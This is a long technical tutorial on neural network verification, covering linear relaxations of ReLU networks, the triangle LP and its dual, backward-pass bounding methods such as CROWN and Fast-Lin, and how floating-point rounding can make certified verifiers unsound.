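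They illustrate this with one optimisation run of 200 steps. They first chose the slopes by a quick rule, and a linear program on the resulting intervals gave a much better bound than the backward pass. As the slopes improved, the backward pass soon gave a better bound than that program. A new linear program on the improved intervals then gave a slightly better bound still.

Query C is a small example with the same order of results, even without any optimisation. The linear program on the interval [-1, 3] returns -0.15. A backward pass for z4 with slopes of 0 instead gives the interval [-1, 2], and a second backward pass, for the margin, then gives 2.1 - a4 ≥ 2.1 - 2(a1 + a2)/3 ≥ 2.1 - 2(x1 + 2)/3, which is at least 0.1.

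This is consistent with the induction. α-CROWN meets both of the induction's conditions, so it can't give a tighter bound than LP-ALL, and the linear program it beats uses worse intervals. If each limit of each neuron had its own slopes, the best slopes would reach the LP optimum in each layer in turn and give exactly LP-ALL's bound. Gradient steps may not find those slopes.

Separate slopes also take a lot of memory. In the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, each neuron needs a slope for every unstable neuron in the layers before it, for a total of up to 45 million slopes for the lower limits alone. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reduces this to 45,000 by sharing one set of slopes among all the neurons in a layer. A shared set can't be the best choice for every neuron, so some bounds may be looser.

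*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that the α,β-CROWN team left out LP tightening for this reason. The team used integer programs to narrow as many intervals as the time limit allowed, and used α-CROWN for the intervals that remained. α-CROWN has changed little since. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes it as starting from interval arithmetic and recomputing every layer's interval with backward passes at each gradient step.

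### Which neurons to refine

A verifier that splits neurons into their two cases may have to bound thousands or millions of subproblems. Recomputing every interval in each one would take too much computation, because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing tools therefore compute the hidden intervals once, at the start, and then optimise only the output bound.

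*Clip-and-Verify* updates some of the intervals after each split. If a split fixes a neuron as inactive, for example, the constraint z ≤ 0 becomes a linear constraint on the inputs, and the verifier narrows the intervals of selected neurons to the inputs that satisfy it. Like Ehlers's intervals, these only have to hold for part of the input region. Narrowing them requires solving small optimisation problems, which the method does by sorting on a GPU, in about 0.003 seconds per round. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds even when restricted to ten steps, and its intervals were about as accurate.

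To select the neurons, *Clip-and-Verify* scores each one by multiplying u|l|/(u - l), the largest vertical error of the triangle, by a measure of how strongly the neuron lowers the output bound. This score comes from an earlier rule for choosing which neuron to split. The results below are for refining 20 neurons per layer, chosen at random or by score, and for refining all of them. Both benchmarks are image classifiers from the competition.

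| Benchmark | Neurons refined | Seconds per query | Subproblems per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 per layer, random | 18.1 | 381 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 per layer, by score | 15.1 | 342 |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 22.7 | 278 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 per layer, random | 29.1 | 712 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 per layer, by score | 24.3 | 640 |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 36.5 | 521 |

Refining every neuron gives the fewest subproblems but takes the longest overall, because each subproblem takes longer to solve. When only ten neurons per layer were refined, choosing them by score was barely faster than choosing them at random (16.2 against 16.3 seconds on Tiny ImageNet). An exception was a control benchmark called lsnc, where refining every neuron was the fastest option, at 7.7 seconds in total compared with 13.4 seconds for refining none. The best number to refine seems to depend on the network.

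The score measures how much error a triangle adds, not how much a better interval could remove. In query C with z4 in [-1, 3], all three unstable neurons score 0.75. The fourth neuron's triangle has error 0.75 and a4 has weight 1 in the margin, while the first two neurons each have error 1 and weight 0.75. But before any split, only the interval of z4 can shrink, because those of z1 and z2 are exact.

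In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) use rules of the same kind to choose a small set of neurons for stronger constraints that link several neurons together. With this method added, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries on digit classifiers with 17% less running time. That gain reflects both the choice of neurons and the stronger constraints.

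Integer programming is still used when networks are small enough. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN optimises the hidden intervals and the output bound together by gradient steps and, on smaller networks, then passes the resulting intervals to an integer program.

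## Writing, solving and checking the linear program

When every hidden neuron has a proven interval, a verifier can write one linear program for the margin. Let a^(0) be the input, and let z^(k) and a^(k) be the lists of pre-activations and outputs in hidden layer k, where k runs from 1 to L. Layer k has weights W^(k) and constants b^(k). The margin is a linear expression c·a^(L) + d in the last hidden layer's outputs. The triangle LP minimises c·a^(L) + d subject to these constraints:

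- a^(0) lies in the input region, which for a box means two inequalities per input
- z^(k) = W^(k)·a^(k-1) + b^(k) for every hidden layer
- a = z for every neuron that is always active, and a = 0 for every neuron that is always inactive
- a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l) for every unstable neuron

Replacing the last line with a = max(0, z) would turn the program back into exact verification.

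Each hidden neuron adds at most two variables, one equation and three inequalities. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) describes the triangle relaxation as the tightest published at the time whose number of variables and constraints grows only linearly with the number of neurons. But the equations still contain every weight, so fully connecting two layers of 1,000 neurons adds a million coefficients.

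### Query A by hand

The margin for query A is 2.5 - a1 - a2. As in the backward pass for z4, adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the margin is at least -0.5 at every feasible point.

The program reaches this value at x = (1, 0), where the triangles allow a1 = a2 = 1.5. At this input the network computes a1 = a2 = 1 and has a margin of 0.5. The program reaches the same value at every other point on the edge x1 = 1. At the corner (1, 1), for example, it allows a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, although the network computes a2 = 0.

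The optimum of the triangle LP is exactly -0.5, so the LP doesn't prove the property, even though it is true. A better solver can't change this, because each triangle limits only its own neuron's output and the program has no separate limit on the sum of the outputs.

The result is better for query B. Its margin, a1 + a2 - x1 + 0.2, contains a1 and a2 with positive signs, so minimising it pushes both outputs down onto the lower sides of their triangles, which lie on the ReLU's graph. Averaging the constraints a1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≥ z1 gives a1 ≥ z1/2. Similarly, a2 ≥ z2/2. Since z1/2 + z2/2 = x1, the margin is at least 0.2, which is also the exact minimum.

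### Deriving the dual

Both hand proofs multiply constraints by chosen numbers and add the results. The Lagrangian dual is a systematic search for the best numbers. Its derivation moves the constraints into the objective, each with its own multiplier:

- μ, of either sign, for each equation z = W·a + b
- λ_low, zero or positive, for the lower sides, a ≥ max(0, z)
- λ_up, zero or positive, for the upper edge

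The new objective is the margin, plus μ times (z - W·a - b), minus λ_low times (a - max(0, z)), plus λ_up times the amount by which a exceeds the upper edge. At a point that satisfies all the constraints, the μ terms are zero and the λ terms are zero or negative, so the new objective is no greater than the margin. Minimising it over the larger set defined only by the input region and the limits l ≤ z ≤ u therefore gives a valid lower bound on the margin, for any μ and any nonnegative λ_low and λ_up.

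This minimisation is easy because no term links one neuron's variables to another's. It falls into three parts.

The outputs a are now unbounded, so the minimum is minus infinity unless each output's total coefficient is zero. Let λ = λ_up - λ_low. This condition is then λ = -c in the last hidden layer and λ^(k) = (W^(k+1))ᵀ·μ^(k+1) in any earlier layer k, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. The μ values of one layer therefore determine the λ values of the layer before.

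The expression is linear in the input, which ranges over a box, so at the optimum each coordinate is at one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

For each pre-activation z, the remaining one-variable problem is to minimise μz + λ_low·max(0, z) - λ_up·u(z - l)/(u - l) over [l, u]. The expression is linear on each side of 0, so it is enough to check z = l, 0 and u.

One more simplification removes all the sign conditions. Raising λ_low and λ_up by the same amount leaves λ unchanged but can only lower the neuron's minimum, because the upper edge never lies below the ReLU. Salman and colleagues show that it is therefore best to use λ_up alone when λ is positive and λ_low alone when λ is negative. This leaves an unconstrained maximisation over one number μ per hidden neuron.

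For query A, c is (-1, -1), so λ is 1 for both neurons. Each neuron contributes the minimum of μz - (z/2 + 1) over [-2, 2], which is -1 - 2·abs(μ - 1/2). The input contributes -abs(μ1 + μ2) - abs(μ1 - μ2). Adding the constant 2.5 gives the bound

0.5 - 2·abs(μ1 - 1/2) - 2·abs(μ2 - 1/2) - abs(μ1 + μ2) - abs(μ1 - μ2).

| μ1 = μ2 | Certified lower bound on query A |
|---|---|
| 0 | -1.5 |
| 0.25 | -1 |
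| 0.5 | -0.5 |
| 1 | -3.5 |

All four bounds are correct. Setting both multipliers to 0 gives the same bound as interval arithmetic, and setting both to 1/2 gives the optimum of the triangle LP. Wong and Kolter's 2018 one-pass method sets μ by a fixed rule, from the last layer to the first.

### Strong duality without an interior point

Salman and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that the best dual bound equals the optimum of the relaxed program, provided that the functions bounding each activation have limited steepness (a finite Lipschitz constant). Weak duality alone does not guarantee this equality.

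For ReLU networks, this also follows from linear programming theory, because strong duality holds for any linear program with a finite optimum. The theorem is needed for activations such as tanh, whose convex hulls have curved boundaries. Strong duality for such programs is usually proved with Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly, but Salman and colleagues give two small networks in which no such point exists.

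In one of them, a neuron has weight 0 and constant -1, so z is always -1, but the verifier has given it the loose interval [-1, 1]. At the left end of this interval the triangle narrows to the single point a = 0, so no value of a lies strictly between the upper and lower sides. The other can occur when a verifier splits neurons into active and inactive cases. Suppose an input between -1 and 1 passes through one ReLU, and its output a feeds a second neuron with z = a - 1. If the verifier restricts the second neuron to its active case, z ≥ 0, then a must be at least 1, which the first ReLU's triangle allows only at its top corner.

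Their proof avoids the condition by loosening the program slightly and bounding how far the optimum can fall. They allow a small error in each equation and a little slack in each bound on an output. They then show, layer by layer, that the values a layer can reach move by at most a constant times the size of these changes. The optimum p therefore falls by at most a constant C times that size.

The lowest achievable margin is a function of the amount of loosening. The points on or above its graph form a convex set, because the loosened program is convex. By the previous step, this set lies on or above an upside-down cone with its tip at zero loosening and height p. The region under the cone is also convex, so a plane separates the two sets. The plane can't be vertical, because the region under the cone extends in every horizontal direction. The plane's slopes are the multipliers, and the bound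 they give is p.

### Dualising the network itself

The derivation above starts from the triangle relaxation, so its bound can't be tighter than the relaxation's. Taking the dual of the exact verification problem instead seems more promising. This keeps the equation a = max(0, z) and gives it a multiplier λ of either sign. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues did this in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. Weak duality holds even for nonconvex problems, so every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound.

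The best such bound is again the optimum of the triangle LP. Dvijotham and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, and Salman and colleagues extended it to other activations (Theorem 4.2).

Query A shows why. After dualising, neuron 1 contributes the minimum of μz - max(0, z) over [-2, 2]. The candidates are -2μ at z = -2, 0 at z = 0, and 2μ - 2 at z = 2. The smallest is -1 - 2·abs(μ - 1/2), the same value as with the triangle. The two duals therefore agree for every μ, not only the best one.

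This happens because the neuron's term, μz - λa, is linear in z and a, so it has the same minimum over the triangle as over the ReLU's graph. The multipliers remove the links between neurons, so each neuron's term is minimised separately, using only that neuron's graph over its own interval.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove the result by algebra, comparing the values at l, 0 and u. Salman and colleagues use convex conjugates, which also work for curved activations. The conjugate of a function f at slope s is the maximum of sz - f(z) over the interval. It determines how high a line of slope s can be raised before it touches the graph from below. A line lies below f exactly when it lies below the greatest convex function under f, so the two functions have the same conjugate. When λ is negative, the neuron's minimum is a multiple of such a conjugate, so replacing the activation with that convex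 function does not change this minimum. When λ is positive, the same argument applies to the activation turned upside down, and hence to its concave upper bound. The proof covers sigmoid, tanh and step functions, and max pooling over separate windows.

On query A, the exact minimum is 0.5, and no choice of multipliers gives a lower bound above -0.5. To close the gap, a dual method would have to keep several neurons, or a neuron and its inputs, together in one of the small minimisations.

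The direct dual has the practical advantage of needing no formula for the hull, only a way to minimise μz - λa over the graph, which for a sigmoid takes a short calculation. It also works when the input region isn't convex. If an attacker may change at most k pixels, for instance, the program sorts the pixels by how much each can contribute and takes the k largest.

### Choosing a solver

The primal and dual programs have the same optimum, so the choice between them depends on speed and on what the solver returns if it stops early.

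General-purpose solvers use two classical methods. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, while interior-point methods move through the inside of the set and solve a large system of equations at every step. Salman and colleagues used ECOS, an interior-point solver, because they found it the fastest open-source option for their programs. They give the example of a network with 10,000 neurons and ten test images, which needs about 100,000 programs. At an assumed ten seconds each, these would take 11 days on one machine. In total they solved around 100 million programs. Solving times grew with the width and depth of the network, and with the depth of the neuron. Programs for networks trained to be robust took longer to solve than those for normally trained networks, the reverse of what happens with integer programs. Salman and colleagues suspect that this is because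 their code didn't simplify stable neurons.

The method of Dvijotham and colleagues instead improves the multipliers by supergradient steps, which are gradient steps for a concave function with corners. Each step takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network, doesn't require solving a system of equations, and runs well on a GPU.

Bunel and colleagues refined this in 2020 with Lagrangian decomposition. They make two copies of every pre-activation, one for the linear layer that computes it and one for the triangle that uses it, and dualise only the constraint that the copies are equal. Once the multipliers are fixed, every subproblem has a closed-form solution, which for an unstable ReLU means comparing the triangle's three corners. The method then changes each multiplier in proportion to the difference between its two copies.

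On query A with μ1 = μ2 = 0.25, the optimum over neuron 1's triangle is at z1 = 2, the triangle's right-hand corner. The optimum of the input subproblem is at x1 = 1, and with x2 = 0 this gives z1 = 1. The difference of 1 is positive, so the step raises μ1 towards its best value, 1/2.

Eliminating the outputs a from this formulation gives the dual in μ alone derived above. Dvijotham and colleagues use a second set of free multipliers, λ. They keep limits on a, so the bound remains finite when λ doesn't match the next layer's μ, but the mismatch weakens the bound. This is consistent with a theorem of Bunel and colleagues that, for ReLU networks and the same μ, the decomposition's bound is at least as good as the older one. The two bounds are equal at the optimum.

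Bunel and colleagues tested both methods inside branch and bound, which splits neurons into their two cases and bounds each resulting subproblem. They used three convolutional networks trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with a limit of one hour per property. Gurobi solved one subproblem at a time on a single CPU, while the dual methods processed 200 to 300 in parallel on a GPU. The proximal method in the table adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement between copies, which makes it possible to calculate the best step size.

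| Network | Bounding method | Mean seconds | Mean subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Gurobi | 1,589 | 1,343 | 10.6% |
| Base | Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | 427 | 5,313 | 6.5% |
| Base | Decomposition, supergradient | 377 | 5,080 | 5.8% |
| Base | Decomposition, proximal | 369 | 4,569 | 5.8% |
| Deep | Gurobi | 3,007 | 300 | 54.0% |
| Deep | Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | 509 | 1,992 | 9.6% |
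| Deep | Decomposition, supergradient | 390 | 1,784 | 7.2% |
| Deep | Decomposition, proximal | 385 | 1,656 | 6.8% |

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) develops the same two solvers as the bounding step of a complete verifier. On the base network, Gurobi needed about a quarter as many subproblems as the dual methods, because it solved each program to optimality, but it took about four times as long overall. On the deep network, its low count partly reflects the runs it never finished. Most of the gain comes from moving to parallel dual bounds on a GPU, which cut timeouts on the deep network from 54% to 9.6%. The better dual cut them further, to 6.8%. The comparison sets one CPU against a GPU, which Bunel and colleagues defend by arguing that parallelism is a large part of their methods' advantage.

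More recent GPU solvers for general linear programs, such as PDLP, also take first-order steps, repeatedly multiplying by the constraint matrix instead of solving systems of equations with it. According to *GEAR* (2026), which applies bounds from neural network verification to other nonlinear optimisation problems, PDLP speeds up one large program, while *GEAR* runs many small bounding problems in parallel. Branch and bound produces many small problems, so PDLP seems better suited to bounding a single margin on a very large network.

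CPU solvers are still useful. *Fit-LRP* (2026) describes linear programming as centred on the CPU and lists the lack of GPU support as a limitation of its own method. But this CPU method can outperform the best GPU branch and bound on the hardest safety properties of control systems, because tighter bounds leave far fewer subproblems.

If the relaxation has only one upper and one lower line per neuron, a solver is usually unnecessary. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that substituting the lines backwards through the network gives the same bound as a standard solver under mild conditions, with far less computation. The triangle has two lower sides, so a solver can still tighten the bound by combining them.

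### What a solver returns when it stops early

A primal solver maintains a point (x, z, a) that satisfies the constraints. The margin at that point is at least the optimum and may be far above it, so it is not a certified lower bound.

Suppose the constant in query A were 1.9 instead of 2.5. The property would be false, because a1 + a2 = 2 at (1, 0) gives a margin of -0.1. A primal solver that starts at the origin with a1 = a2 = 0 has a margin of 1.9 there. A verifier that ran out of time and reported this number as its bound would certify a false property. A dual solver that stopped at μ1 = μ2 = 0.25 would return -1.6, which is loose but correct.

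Salman and colleagues recommend the dual for activations with curved hulls, partly for this reason and partly because it is an unconstrained problem. For ReLU networks, they regard either program as suitable for a standard solver. The dual simplex method, which Gurobi can use, also produces valid bounds before it finishes, but each iteration takes a long time. When Bunel and colleagues stopped Gurobi after roughly the time that 400 proximal steps take, the bounds became much worse and the running time didn't fall by a comparable amount.

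We can get a valid bound from any solver's output by putting only its values of μ into the dual formula. If a first-order solver returns μ1 = μ2 = 0.499 for query A, the formula gives -0.502. The small error in the multipliers loosens the bound by 0.002 but leaves it valid.

### Rounding errors

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and accept points that violate the constraints by a small tolerance, often around one millionth, so a reported optimum of 0.0000001 does not prove that the true optimum is positive.

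Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such errors into counterexamples. Their target was MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which relies on Gurobi. The networks classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, and had been trained against PGD attacks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Darken an image gradually until the verifier only just declares the network robust around it. A change in brightness of less than one ten-millionth would reverse the verdict.
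2. Use the verifier to find the permitted input with the smallest margin, which is now barely positive.
3. Add tiny random changes to this input, keeping those that lower the margin, until the running network misclassifies it.

The final image lies inside the permitted region, although the verifier has reported that no such image exists. The third step works because tiny changes to the input make the output fluctuate irregularly. In the plotted case, no ReLU had changed from active to inactive, so the fluctuation came entirely from rounding error. Different implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a common software library, have different errors, so each needs its own counterexample.

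If a continuous network is robust around some input of a class but doesn't assign every input to that class, it must have inputs whose smallest margin is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. Dimming an image is one way to find such an input. An attacker who can choose only the input needs a margin about as small as the rounding error, so a certified bound of 0.1 on an ordinary network is much safer from this attack than a bound of 0.0000001.

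Attackers who can also choose the weights don't have this restriction. Jia and Rinard showed that such attackers can induce wrong results from CROWN, a verifier that uses backward passes and no solver. They argue that safety margins chosen by hand can't fix the problem, and that a verifier has to account for rounding in both its own computation and the network's. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a related 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in the integer-programming solver.

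### Exact certificates

Checking dual multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, so a program can do it with exact fractions and remove the verifier's rounding errors. This works even if the solver that found the multipliers used floating-point numbers. The weights can also be written exactly, since every floating-point number is a fraction.

Gokavarapu gives two such checks. In both, the constraints have the form "linear expression ≤ number", and the certificate is a list of non-negative fractions, one per constraint. The first check adds up the weighted constraints and compares the total with the claimed bound. For query A the certificate is:

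| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| a1 - z1/2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| a2 - z2/2 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| z1 - x1 - x2 ≤ 0 | 1/2 |
| z2 - x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1/2 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 |

The left sides add up to a1 + a2 and the right sides to 3, which proves the bound -0.5. Gokavarapu shows that a certificate of this kind exists for every linear inequality that holds at all feasible points of the program, as long as the coefficients are rational and the program is feasible.

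The other check proves that a program has no solution. The left sides must cancel and the right sides must add up to a negative number, giving a contradiction such as 0 ≤ -0.1. This is a Farkas certificate, and it suits verifiers that add the negated property, as Ehlers's method does. That method gave query A the constraint a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5 and the narrower upper edges a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two upper edges, 0.8 times each equation for z, 1.6 times x1 ≤ 1, and the new constraint gives exactly 0 ≤ -0.1.

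A Farkas certificate needs at most d + 1 constraints, where d is the number of variables, however many constraints the program has. Query A has six variables, and the certificate above uses six constraints.

A complete proof must certify the intervals as well as the final program, because the upper edges depend on the intervals. In the last example, the edge a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4 is valid only if z is at least -0.5 for every input that might violate the property. Proving this requires a separate certificate, which derives x1 ≥ 0.5 from a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5 and the original edges. For a deep network, a full proof contains certificates for the intervals of every unstable neuron. Gokavarapu's examples have only one or two ReLUs, so they don't show how large such proofs become.

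Converting a solver's decimals to fractions can also invalidate a certificate. If the solver returns 0.3333 where the exact multiplier is 1/3, the left sides no longer cancel and the check fails. The dual in μ avoids this problem because the verifier can round μ to any convenient fractions, calculate λ from them exactly, and evaluate the formula in exact arithmetic. The bound is always valid, though rounding may make it slightly weaker.

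A verifier that uses exact arithmetic proves a statement about the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network computes with rounding. Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can make the two differ by any amount, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2^53 + 1 isn't representable and rounds to 2^53, while 2^53 - 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A network can contain such a sum, and later layers can use its result to switch a hidden behaviour on or off.

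They built networks that detect the order or precision of the additions in this way and behave differently in different environments. Every verifier they tested certified properties that the running network violated. Full-precision verification doesn't help unless the deployed network also runs in full precision. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives bounds that contain the exact result. These bounds also contain the computed result if the verifier uses the order of additions that gives the most extreme values. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as one way to make certificates hold for deployed networks. Jia and Rinard likewise suggest networks with quantised weights.

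## Replacing the solver with one backward pass

Any choice of the multipliers μ gives a valid bound on the margin, so a verifier can set them by a rule instead of searching for the best ones. A backward pass does this in one sweep from the margin to the input, without a solver. Two of the earlier intervals for z4 came from such passes.

### The algorithm

The pass carries a linear expression that is never greater than the margin. At the start, this expression is the margin itself, c·a^(L) + d. The pass repeats steps 1 and 2 for each hidden layer, from the last to the first, and then finishes with step 3:

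1. Replace every output a with a linear function of its pre-activation z. For a stable neuron this is z or 0, which is exact. For an unstable neuron, the choice depends on the sign of a's coefficient in the current expression. If the coefficient is positive, use the lower line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. If it is negative, use the triangle's upper edge, u(z - l)/(u - l).
2. Replace every z with W·a + b, so that the expression depends on the outputs of the layer before.
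3. When only the inputs remain, minimise the expression over the input region.

Step 1 never increases the expression. Where a has a positive coefficient, the step replaces a with αz, which is never greater than a. Where the coefficient is negative, it replaces a with the upper edge, which is never smaller than a.

After the last substitution, the expression has the form A·x + b. Over a box of radius ε around x0, it is smallest when each input is at the end of its range that lowers the expression, so the minimum is A·x0 + b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the length of A replaces that sum.

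Salman and colleagues warn that the sign in step 1 must come from the current expression, not from a single weight matrix. An early neuron's coefficient combines every path from that neuron to the margin, so it can be negative even if all the neuron's outgoing weights are positive.

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the competition-winning verifier, one bounding pass takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients during training. The two passes have the same structure, but the verifier multiplies by the slope of a bounding line instead of a derivative. A program can bound many quantities at once by giving each its own row in a matrix. The signs of the coefficients can differ between rows, so the same neuron may use its upper edge in one row and its lower line in another.

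The backward pass saves computation by using one lower line per neuron, while the triangle LP keeps both lower sides of every triangle. *GEAR* describes the same trade-off for products of variables, where a linear program keeps all the planes that enclose a product and a backward pass picks one by the sign of the product's coefficient.

### Queries A and B

In query A, both outputs have negative coefficients, so the pass uses the two upper edges, as the hand proof did. It doesn't use the lower lines, so every choice of their slopes gives -0.5, the optimum of the triangle LP.

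Query B depends entirely on the slopes. In its margin, a1 + a2 - x1 + 0.2, both outputs have positive coefficients, so the pass replaces them with α1·z1 and α2·z2, which gives

(α1 + α2 - 1)·x1 + (α1 - α2)·x2 + 0.2.

Its minimum over the box is 0.2 - abs(α1 + α2 - 1) - abs(α1 - α2), which equals 0.2 minus twice the larger of abs(α1 - 1/2) and abs(α2 - 1/2).

| α1 | α2 | Certified lower bound on query B |
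|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | -0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | -0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Slopes of 1/2 give 0.2, the exact minimum. The pass proves the property whenever both slopes lie strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. If each slope is either 0 or 1, all four combinations give -0.8, which is no better than interval arithmetic.

The lower bound a ≥ αz is a weighted average of the sides a ≥ z and a ≥ 0, with weights α and 1 - α. The hand proof of query B weighted the two sides equally, which corresponds to a slope of α = 1/2.

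### Why a pass can't beat the triangle LP

Once a verifier has fixed the intervals, every point of a neuron's triangle lies on or below the upper edge. It also satisfies a ≥ αz, because αz is a weighted average of the two lower sides. Each substitution in the pass is therefore valid at every feasible point of the triangle LP, including points that no real input produces. The pass's result is no greater than the margin at any of those points, so it can't exceed the LP's optimum.

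The dual gives a second proof, which also shows what the pass is doing. In the dual derived earlier, λ = -c in the last hidden layer, and each earlier λ is the transposed weight matrix times the next layer's μ. Salman and colleagues analyse a rule that goes backwards through the layers and sets each unstable neuron's μ from its λ:

- If λ is positive, μ = λ·u/(u - l).
- If λ is negative, μ = αλ.

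For stable neurons, μ equals λ if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. These values satisfy all the dual constraints, so the dual formula gives a valid bound, which by weak duality is at most the optimum of the triangle LP.

The backward pass computes this same bound. In its expression, each output has coefficient -λ and each pre-activation has coefficient -μ. If λ is positive, the neuron's term in the dual is -λ·u|l|/(u - l), which is the constant that the upper edge adds to the expression. If λ is negative, the term is the minimum of abs(λ)·(max(0, z) - αz), which is 0, and the lower line also adds no constant.

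For a given λ, the rule maximizes each neuron's own term. Only one value of μ does this when λ is positive, but when λ is negative, every μ between λ and 0 does, and α selects one of them. Salman and colleagues call the algorithm greedy because it ignores how that choice affects the λ values of earlier layers.

In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved that the backward pass finds the exact optimum of a weaker linear program, one with a single upper and a single lower line per neuron instead of a triangle. The proof requires both methods to use the same lines for every interval as well as for the final bound.

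The second condition matters because the program also contains the limits l ≤ z ≤ u. Suppose the margin is a4, the output of the example's fourth neuron. Slopes of 0 in the first layer give the interval [-1, 2] for z4. If the final pass then uses slopes of 1 everywhere, it gets a4 ≥ z4 ≥ 2·x1 - 1, so its lower bound on a4 is -3. The linear program with the same lines also contains z4 ≥ -1, so its optimum is -1. If the interval had also come from slopes of 1, the limit would have been -3 and the two results would agree.

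### Which slopes the methods use

Several groups published versions of this algorithm in 2018 and 2019. Some derived it by substituting bounds through the network, and others by constructing a solution to the dual problem. Salman and colleagues showed that the methods differ mainly in the slope they use for the lower bound on each ReLU.

Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify give the lower line the same slope as the upper edge, u/(u - l), so the two lines form a parallelogram. Wong and Kolter derived their bound from the dual. Their theorem covers any slope between 0 and 1, but their algorithm uses u/(u - l) and gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. CROWN (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018) and DeepPoly choose the slope separately for each neuron. For ReLU they take 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the two lines smaller. α-CROWN, from Xu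 and colleagues, starts from such a choice and then optimises every slope.

The area rule is easy to derive. The area between the upper edge and the line αz over [l, u] is (u - l)(u - α(u + l))/2. This is linear in α, so the smallest area is at one end: at α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and at α = 0 if it is smaller. For the interval [-0.5, 2], the areas are:

| Set | Area on [-0.5, 2] |
|---|---|
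| Lower slope 0 | 2.5 |
| Lower slope 0.8, the parallelogram | 1 |
| Lower slope 1 | 0.625 |
| Triangle | 0.5 |

Over any interval, the parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle. The relaxation that uses the better of slopes 0 and 1 never has a larger area than the parallelogram, and the two areas are equal only for a symmetric interval. The CROWN paper reported that adaptive slopes gave larger certified bounds than Fast-Lin, and Salman and colleagues agree that CROWN and DeepPoly can achieve better results than Fast-Lin.

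But a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better bound on a particular margin, because the area doesn't reflect how the neurons' errors combine. On [-2, 2], the area is 4 for every slope, yet the bound on query B ranges from -0.8 to 0.2. The parallelogram's slope is 1/2 there, so Fast-Lin proves query B and CROWN doesn't. If the margin were a1 + a2 + 0.2, the ranking would reverse. Slopes of 0 would give the exact minimum, 0.2, while slopes of 1/2 would give x1 + 0.2, which can be as low as -0.8.

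| Method | Lower slope | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0, with a flat upper line too | -1.5 | -0.8 |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, Wong and Kolter's algorithm | u/(u - l) | -0.5 | 0.2 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or 1 | -0.5 | -0.8 |
| α-CROWN with the best slopes | any value from 0 to 1 | -0.5 | 0.2 |
| Triangle LP | both lower sides | -0.5 | 0.2 |

Interval arithmetic is the coarsest member of this family. It bounds an unstable neuron's output by the flat lines 0 and u, which form a rectangle around the triangle. These lines don't depend on z, so substitution stops after one layer and the bound is no longer a function of the inputs. Interval arithmetic also bounds stable neurons by constants, with the same result.

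Between the two extremes, a verifier can choose how many layers to go back for each bound. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes a single algorithm with this number as a setting for each layer. Query C, whose margin is 2.1 - a4, shows its effect:

| How far each bound goes back | Interval for z4 | Bound on query C |
|---|---|---|
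| One layer everywhere (interval arithmetic) | [-1, 3] | -0.9 |
| To the input for the margin only (CROWN-IBP) | [-1, 3] | -0.15 |
| To the input for every neuron (CROWN, Fast-Lin) | [-1, 2] | 0.1 |

Tang's algorithm also intersects each new interval with the one from interval arithmetic, so a pass with badly chosen slopes can't loosen it.

### What differs between methods with equal bounds

Salman and colleagues report that DeepZ and Fast-Lin give numerically identical bounds, and so do DeepPoly and CROWN. The tools are still not interchangeable.

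DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding errors in their own floating-point computation. CROWN does not, and Jia and Rinard exploited this weakness. Two verifiers that implement the same formula can therefore differ in whether their certificates are reliable when the bound is close to zero.

When its bound is too loose, Neurify splits the problem into cases and searches for concrete adversarial examples. Its developers also used the bound in training.

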